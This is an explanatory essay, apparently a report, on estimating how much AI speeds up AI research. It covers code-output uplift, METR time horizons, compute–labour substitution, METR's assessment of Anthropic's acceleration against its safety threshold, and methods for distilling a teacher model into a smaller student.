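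AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines would mean a 22.6-fold speedup on low-stakes code and a 2.8-fold speedup on high-stakes code, for an uplift of 2.49. Across the splits Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. Also correcting for wordiness lowers that range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

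Some of the new code may be worth very little. People at METR have used agents to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Nate Rush, a colleague who read a draft, thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but considered the argument for it weak. He suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, real output has risen by only about 2.5 times. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's estimate. A reader of the Kwa note described a similar pattern in product work, where their team can now test more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

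Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the whole trend. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. The calculation also leaves out any speedup from AI in work other than coding. If other work went even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable for spring 2026, but Rush's version fits the public data nearly as well. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling its own merged code to see how much of it was needed.

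### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark doesn't rely on people's opinions, but it measures what a model can do alone rather than uplift. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

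GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of this length can be far from 50%.

METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for the plot as it stood before November 2026. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were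 still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Naam argues that data from real work show much slower growth in time horizons than METR's trend predicts. The 80% time horizons at OpenAI and Google are only minutes long, but he puts more weight on the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew so much more slowly from June to October that it fell further behind METR's trend.

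The different ways of measuring human time, described earlier, explain part of the gap in level. Scoring explains part of it too. In follow-up work, agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score. But if real work made every task harder by the same factor, the time horizon would still double at the same rate, so Naam's claim about growth needs another answer.

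The best reply is that the growth rate depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks (23% and 13% in March, 46% and 35% in October) are enough for a rough calculation. Fitting a curve like METR's through each pair, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
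|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizon lies well outside the range they cover. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and METR could both be right. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, while the length of task they finish reliably hardly changed. The 50% horizon on real work grew almost as fast as the benchmark's, and faster than the seven-month doubling trend of earlier years.

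The slow growth at 80% still gives Naam some support. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, so its benchmark seems to leave out something that makes short, ordinary jobs fail. Vague requests and missing context are likely causes, and a stronger model may not fix either.

The short horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. If real work follows the same pattern, a small change in the success rate could move an 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Naam's figures of nine and 16 minutes both fall within that range, so the multiples he derives from them are less precise than they look.

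METR has also tried measuring in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best models tested are now out of date and the estimate of human spending is very uncertain, but a research manager could use this measure directly because it includes the cost of both the agent and its experiments.

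### What to measure together

Each of these methods fails in a different way, so a company should use several at once. The first row of the table describes a trial that METR couldn't have run. When a new internal model is ready, the company gives it to a random half of the staff two weeks before the others, who keep using the previous model. Nobody has to work without AI, so few people have a reason to refuse.

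| Measure | How to collect it | Error it catches | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered access to a new model | Compare the finished work of the two halves, with reviewers who don't know which model helped | Staff overrating a new tool | The gain over having no AI |
| Survey on value and speed | Ask the same staff every quarter, and ask their managers too | Fast work on things that hardly matter | Optimism that staff and managers share |
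| Time records | Ask a sample of staff at random moments what they are doing | A wrong coding share in a calculation like Kwa's | Whether the time was well spent |
| Code output | Check a sample of changes for padding, and again after three months for use | Reported gains that leave no trace in the code | Gains in design and analysis |
| Fixed set of internal tasks | Rerun the set with every new model | A change in task mix that looks like progress | Performance on vague or messy work |
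| Logs of real tasks | Record human time, outcome and every correction | Benchmark gains that don't carry over to daily work | Whether the model or the choice of tasks changed |

Disagreements between these measures are often the most useful result. If code output doubles while managers see no more value, the company should look for padding and side projects. If results improve on the fixed tasks but not in the logs, researchers may be delegating harder work, or the failures may come from poor instructions and broken tools. A company can tell which by reading a few dozen failed sessions.

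The staggered rollout needs a fairly large staff. In METR's second trial, the confidence interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide, and halving it would take roughly four times as much data. One model may be only 10% more useful than the last, so a small company would have to pool results from several rollouts to learn much. People with early access should also keep the new model's output away from the comparison group, or the measured difference between the groups will shrink.

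METR recommends defining value carefully in the survey and questioning managers as well as the people using the tools. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample. A company can get both kinds of evidence by surveying everyone and reporting the better-informed group's answers separately. It should publish the exact question, the number of answers and the time people spent on them alongside the result, because outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic's 4 meant without those details.

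## Measuring whether the whole company progresses faster

A company can't work out how much sooner its next model will be ready just from how much more its researchers get done, because its supply of chips doesn't grow as the researchers speed up. It can estimate its overall speedup from both labour and compute, or track how quickly its models improve.

### From faster staff to faster progress

The estimate from inputs uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb:

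research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so if staff worked three times as fast and had three times as many chips, research would go three times as fast. If the number of chips stays the same, the compute term drops out, and Kwa's uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

That doubles only the speed of the search for better methods. With a third of progress coming from larger training runs, research on methods has to go 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). Greenblatt's uplift of about 5.3 is based on that 2.5-fold speedup. Redwood Research notes that a similar model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require an uplift of about 8.

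Across the labour exponents Greenblatt finds plausible, the uplift needed varies almost sixfold:

| Labour exponent | Uplift that doubles research on methods | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

Even a perfect staff survey therefore couldn't show whether a company had doubled its pace, because an uplift of 4 would be enough with the first exponent but far too small with the last.

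### Whether labour can replace chips

The rule also fixes how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. It sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute at 1, as Kwa's basic calculation does for code and other work. The general version, with L for labour and C for compute, is:

speedup = [0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With compute fixed, it gives these speedups for research on methods:

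| σ | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 35.4 |

At an uplift of 2.83, the three assumptions give nearly the same answer, but their answers differ enormously once AI does most of the research. If labour and compute are complements, even unlimited labour could speed up the search for methods only 2.2-fold, because testing each idea would still require chips. There is no such limit if they are substitutes. The dispute over these assumptions therefore matters much more for forecasts than for estimates of the present speedup.

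The argument for a strict limit is that researchers have to test ideas about training in training runs, because they can't reliably predict the results by thinking alone. But good researchers get more out of each chip by catching bugs before launching a run, stopping failing runs early, designing smaller experiments and rewriting code to do more work on the same hardware. Greenblatt thinks a σ near 1 is about right, at least until labour or compute has grown about 30-fold.

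In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on research labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their baseline model, they found that labour and compute were substitutes. With a second model, they found that the two were complements. The second model measured research compute relative to the size of the largest current models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be near that size.

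A company with fast researchers and a fixed supply of chips can therefore keep accelerating for a long time if small experiments reveal what will work at full scale, but it will soon hit a limit if the most valuable changes show up only in large runs. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these two models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring progress directly avoids the need to choose an exponent. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews. METR also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and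 records of algorithmic efficiency (how much capability the company gets from a given amount of compute). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A combined score can cover a longer period than any one benchmark, because new tests can be added as models master the old ones. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

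The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Combining benchmarks also requires an assumption about how much harder some tasks are than others. A rise from 90% to 95% on one test might be a bigger advance than a rise from 40% to 60% on another, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

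METR also drew on interviews and internal data. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that pace wouldn't have surprised them. The result surprised METR's staff because they had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make a large overall acceleration difficult.

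#### What caused the acceleration

Besides AI, the most obvious possible cause of the faster progress is more training compute. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, but the old trend already included steady growth, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

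The remaining possible causes of the acceleration are better methods, more staff and AI. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. That estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

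One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Researchers still run the work, and AI assists them. METR heard of early signs that models might soon make important contributions to training by themselves, but the models couldn't yet do so.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The finding is also relevant to the dispute over substitution. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour could make overall progress at most 1.8 times as fast, which is almost exactly METR's central estimate of the speed-up from AI. If Anthropic speeds up much more without extra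 chips, it will be hard to argue for a limit that strict. The low end of METR's range, 1.3, is consistent with every value in the table.

#### How far to trust it

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Zvi puts the full version at about 100 pages. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

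Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had reasons to care how its progress looked, although the redactions don't obviously make that progress look faster or slower.

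METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they let it use their models for free. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access, and it noted that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

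METR said its estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, because agents are taking over more of the research, and because AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact. The estimate could also be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to AECI's focus on checkable tasks, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

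### Other explanations for the rise in scores

Anthropic's slow early progress could explain much of the 1.9 figure, which is a ratio and so rises when the earlier rate is low. If the earlier rate had been 25% higher, the same recent progress would give an acceleration of only 1.5. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Understated early scores would seriously undermine the 1.9 estimate. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but the lower estimate is a reason not to treat 1.9 as a precise measurement.

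The faster progress could also be a one-off jump. Claude Mythos Preview appears to belong to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the index normally rises ten points a year and the first model in a larger tier adds nine more. That year's progress would be 1.9 times the usual amount, and the next year's would be back to normal. METR's finding about training compute doesn't completely rule this out, because a company could put a steadily growing supply of chips into one unusually large model.

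The best way to tell a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration is to look at the models that came afterwards. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. But the unreleased models kept improving quickly, which doesn't fit that pattern. Adding the latest of them also raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. This makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but a temporary burst is still possible because the newest three finished training within about four months of one another.

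The choice of tasks is a harder problem, because more models of the same kind won't solve it. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and benchmarks favour the same tasks. A company that gets better at RL will therefore raise its index faster than it improves at choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. METR's own tests show the difference. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

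This is also the strongest support for Naam's argument that tests with automatic scoring select for clear-cut work and so exaggerate what models can do in a real company. But Naam bases his case on OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its staff's tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the acceleration METR found in benchmark scores also appears in the tasks Anthropic's agents finish.

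Revenue offers a rough check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company having to grow faster than before. Any measure that combines several developers can show acceleration for the same reason.

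Anthropic's steady tenfold revenue growth means that the acceleration METR reports isn't yet obvious outside the benchmarks. The growth doesn't refute METR's result, because revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and how many chips are available to serve customers.

None of these explanations rules out a substantial effect from AI. The explanations based on the slow baseline and the checkable tasks seem the most serious to outsiders, since more data from unreleased models would not remove them. Together, they could bring the true acceleration well below 2. An acceleration of about 1.5 would fit the public evidence nearly as well as METR's higher central estimate, which rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

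### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of its pace, or two years of progress in one, as an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that it was well short of a sustained doubling caused by AI.

Part of the argument in that card was weak. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had caused the recent acceleration, earlier models were responsible, so the acceleration didn't count against the model under assessment. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models can speed up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. METR (2026) similarly objected that Anthropic's February risk report gave too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before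 it could automate all of it.

By August the company was much closer to a factor of 2. Its public risk report said AI was speeding up research, but not yet by that much. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2.

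METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends partly on whether AI has to cause the doubling. If any doubling of the company's pace counts, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic right at the threshold. If AI has to cause it, as the April wording implies, the same estimate puts Anthropic slightly short, at 1.8. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the total acceleration would have to reach about 2.25. The doubling must also be "sustained", which one year of data can't show much about. Given a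 plausible range of 1.3 to 3, nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic has reached the threshold under either reading. An early-warning threshold should probably trigger action in that situation, because waiting for certainty defeats its purpose.

Kwa's complaint is that the threshold ignores growth in compute. Using Greenblatt's rule, he calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift rose to just under 3.52, research would go about 5.1 times as fast without crossing the threshold, because only the twofold speedup from labour would count. His figure leaves out diminishing returns. If new ideas get harder to find, some of the extra compute is needed just to maintain the old pace. But a more capable model poses the same risk whether researchers or chips sped up its development, so a company should track its total rate of progress as well as AI's share.

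McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. An exact statement of how Anthropic decides whether it has doubled its pace would be the most useful thing in it. Without one, METR and Anthropic could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the company has reached the threshold.

### What a company should record

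A company can collect better evidence without waiting for an outside assessment. The most direct measure is how much training compute its current methods need to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a certain score took 200 units of compute two years ago, 100 a year ago and 25 today. The compute needed halved in the first year and halved twice in the second, so the company's methods improved twice as fast that year. Unlike a benchmark trend, this measure separates better methods from larger training runs. The tests that define the fixed level should include some open-ended tasks that people score, or the measure will share AECI's bias towards checkable work.

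The company should also log how many experiments its researchers have ready to run, how long each one waits for chips and how many lead to a change in the final training recipe. If agents double the number of experiments but the average wait grows from two days to nine, more agents won't help much. If the wait stays short but few experiments change the recipe, the company is short of good ideas. These records would show a bottleneck well before it affected the score of a finished model.

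A randomised trial could estimate the exponent in Greenblatt's rule. The company would give a random selection of its research teams 50% more experiment compute for a few months, then have reviewers judge every team's results without knowing which teams had the extra chips. Those teams should get about 20% more done if the compute exponent is 0.45, 13% if it is 0.3, and 33% if it is 0.7. A single quarter at one company probably wouldn't be enough to distinguish these reliably, because teams differ so much. But repeating the trial would divert little compute from useful research, since the chips would be used for that either way.

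To separate AI's contribution from everything else, the company also needs records of how headcount, training compute and spending on agents changed over the same period, and of which improvements to the training recipe depended on AI. Asking the people behind each improvement while they still remember the details would be better than asking staff at the end of the year how much faster they feel. Even good records will leave AI's share uncertain, because someone who used an agent can't know how long the improvement would have taken without it.

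Some of this information would help competitors, so a company can reasonably restrict the details to outside auditors and government officials while publishing the overall rate, its definition and its uncertainty. Zvi would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the unredacted METR assessment. A company can use a model to develop its successor for months before the public hears of the model, so updating these figures only at release means reporting an acceleration after much of it has happened. The company should update them whenever a new model becomes available to most of its staff.

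## Choosing what the smaller model learns from

A company that uses its strong model (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student) first has to choose whether the student learns from text the teacher wrote, the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or the teacher's scores for text the student wrote. Many developers now start with the teacher's text and later switch to having the teacher score the student's.

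### Text the teacher wrote

The simplest method is to have the teacher answer a large set of prompts and then fine-tune the student on the answers, which means continuing its training on them with ordinary next-token prediction. The company needs only text from the teacher, and can reuse it for students of any size.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this method for machine translation. Ideally, a student would learn how probable the teacher considers every possible translation of a sentence, but there are far too many to list. Kim and Rush kept only the best translation the teacher could find, which gives this loss:

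loss = −log p(ŷ | x)

Here x is the original sentence, ŷ is the teacher's translation, and p is the probability the student assigns to that translation. After its own training, a large teacher translated every sentence in the training set, and the student trained on those translations instead of the human ones.

This is a crude approximation, since in the German–English tests the teacher's best translation held only 1.3% of its total probability on average. The best student still beat a model trained without distillation by 4.2 points on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations. The gain was 1.7 points when the models searched through several candidate translations. The student also ran ten times as fast as the teacher with little loss of quality.

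A reasoning model's answers can run to thousands of tokens and are often wrong, so developers now sample several per prompt and keep the good ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this to prepare its large models for RL. A model with 72 billion parameters first removed questions whose answers would be hard to check and questions it could answer without writing out its reasoning. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining question. The team threw out solutions that reached a wrong answer, repeated themselves, looked like guesses, or were suspiciously similar to the questions reserved for testing.

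Filtering by correctness skews the data towards easy questions. If the teacher solves an easy question 95% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, ten attempts at each will yield, on average, 9.5 correct solutions to the easy question and one to the hard one. A company can offset this by capping the number of solutions it keeps per question and sampling more on the hard ones. Going from four attempts to 16 at the hard question raises the chance of at least one correct solution from 34% to 81%. A correct answer can still come from bad reasoning, which the student will copy.

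Teacher text is fairly cheap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts typical datasets at around a million prompts and thinks finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. He also points out that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one. A company should therefore fine-tune a small student on a few thousand answers from each candidate teacher before paying to generate a million with its largest model.

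The main weakness of teacher text is that the student never practises continuing its own writing. In training it predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose that, on average, the student makes one slip per thousand tokens that the teacher wouldn't make. Only about 14% of its 2,000-token answers will be free of such slips, and the training text contains no examples of how to recover from these slips. Reasoning text helps somewhat, because the teacher often catches its own errors while working, but a small student makes different errors.

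### The teacher's probabilities

Soft targets add most to the teacher's text when the alternatives have noticeable probabilities, but a good teacher is often nearly certain of its answer. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by introducing a temperature, T. A network first gives each option i a raw score, z_i, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

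Take three options with scores of 4, 2 and 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 leaves their order unchanged but makes the two less likely options much more visible:

| Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and goes back to T = 1 for use. Where the correct answer is known, the loss has two parts:

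loss = α × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − α) × H(correct answer, student at 1)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, which is lowest when the student's probabilities q match the target p. The weight α sets the balance between the correct answer and the soft targets, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the correct answer much less weight. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the soft targets, and the factor T² compensates for this. At T = 2 the signal is about a quarter as strong, so multiplying by 4 keeps the balance roughly the same.

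The best temperature depends on the student. In the handwritten-digit test, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each layer. A student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, probably because it was too small to copy the teacher's very small probabilities, many of which are noise. Kim and Rush tried temperatures from 1 to 2 for translation and found that 1 worked best.

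For a language model, the obstacle is the number of possible tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the teacher produces 100,000 probabilities at every position. At two bytes each, the probabilities for a billion tokens of text would take up 200 terabytes. DeepSeek found storing them impractical, even on disk (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It instead stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer, which is much smaller, and recomputes the probabilities from it during training. This approach also requires access to the teacher's internals, and the two models normally have to share a vocabulary.

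Soft targets alone don't fix the weakness of teacher text, because the student still learns from text it didn't write. In Kim and Rush's tests, matching the teacher's probabilities word by word helped, but training on the teacher's whole translations helped more when translating English to German and about as much when translating Thai to English.

### Scores for the student's own text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own writing. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher calculates the probabilities it would have given at each position in that answer. The training algorithm then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student answers the next prompts. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million.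 On-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.9 times as much on arithmetic and 1.7 times as much on translation.

The simplest version scores only the token the student actually wrote:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.7, and training makes it more likely. So when a long calculation goes wrong at one step, that step can get a bad score while the correct steps before it keep their good scores.

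#### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The company also has to choose how to measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × log(P / Q)

KL divergence gives different results depending on which model comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher first, so it penalizes the student most for giving a low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. Reverse KL puts the student first, so it penalizes the student most for producing outputs the teacher rarely produces.

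The difference matters when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose a problem has two good methods of solution, and the teacher starts on each of them 49% of the time and writes nonsense the other 2%. One student tries to cover both methods and often ends up writing nonsense. Another has mostly learned one method:

| | Method A | Method B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
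| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Focused student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

A lower number is better, so forward KL favours the student that writes nonsense 40% of the time, while reverse KL favours the focused one. The focused student is clearly the better product if users see one answer per question, but it may be the worse starting point for later RL, which needs varied attempts to choose between. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL reduced variety and that the best measure depended on the task.

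Most of the recent recipes use reverse KL. It's convenient for on-policy training because it is an average over the student's outputs, so it can be estimated from text the student generates. But as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, it doesn't account for anything the teacher does that the student never tries. For example, a student that never attempts a proof by induction won't learn induction this way.

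This is one reason to begin with teacher text. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a typical recipe for distilling a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 4-billion-parameter one. The student first trained on 20,000 solutions by a teacher, with a loss that combined forward KL and next-token prediction. It then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 new prompts and trained on those answers with reverse KL.

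#### Cost and failures

The student has to keep writing new text throughout on-policy training, and the company can't reuse that text for another student. The teacher's part takes relatively little time, because the teacher can read a whole answer in one pass, while the student has to write it one token at a time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), running three scoring models instead of one made each training step only 20% longer.

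The teacher can score just the token the student wrote, a short list of likely tokens, or the whole vocabulary. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the one-token version is correct on average and takes the least computation. DeepSeek found it so noisy that training became unstable, so it scored the whole vocabulary instead, which took considerable engineering. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses the one-token version because the full calculation doesn't fit in memory. Scoring the student's 16 most likely tokens, as in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), is a reasonable compromise for a company without DeepSeek's infrastructure.

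The method depends on the teacher accurately scoring text it would never have written itself. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that the student's output determines what the teacher has to score. If a weak student writes a confused argument, the teacher is scoring how best to continue it, and its probabilities may be a poor guide. Agarwal and colleagues likewise assumed that the student could already write adequate answers.

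Interruptions can also bias the training. If a machine fails halfway through an answer and the system restarts the answer from scratch, short answers are more likely to be completed than long ones, and the student learns to write answers that are too short. DeepSeek records every token as the student writes it, so an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

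A company could also train the small model directly with RL, without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with RL on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 samples from R1. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the RL copy scored 47.0% and the distilled copy scored 72.6%. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the RL copy scored 40.2% and the distilled copy scored 57.2%.

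This comparison leaves out the compute needed for the teacher. R1 is about 20 times as large as the student, and DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's post-training, including an earlier version and the fine-tuning data. A company that already owns a strong model can ignore most of that compute, but a company that would have to build the teacher first has to count it.

The Qwen team ran a closer comparison with on-policy distillation. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on teacher outputs, and used only mathematics and coding questions.

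| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, solved within 64 attempts | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | |
| With RL added | 67.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 93.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation took about 93 GPU-hours for each point gained on AIME, and RL took about 1,420. The usual explanation, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives, is that RL produces one number for a whole attempt, while a teacher model gives feedback on every token. A 5,000-token answer therefore yields 5,000 pieces of feedback instead of one, though the feedback on neighbouring tokens overlaps a great deal.

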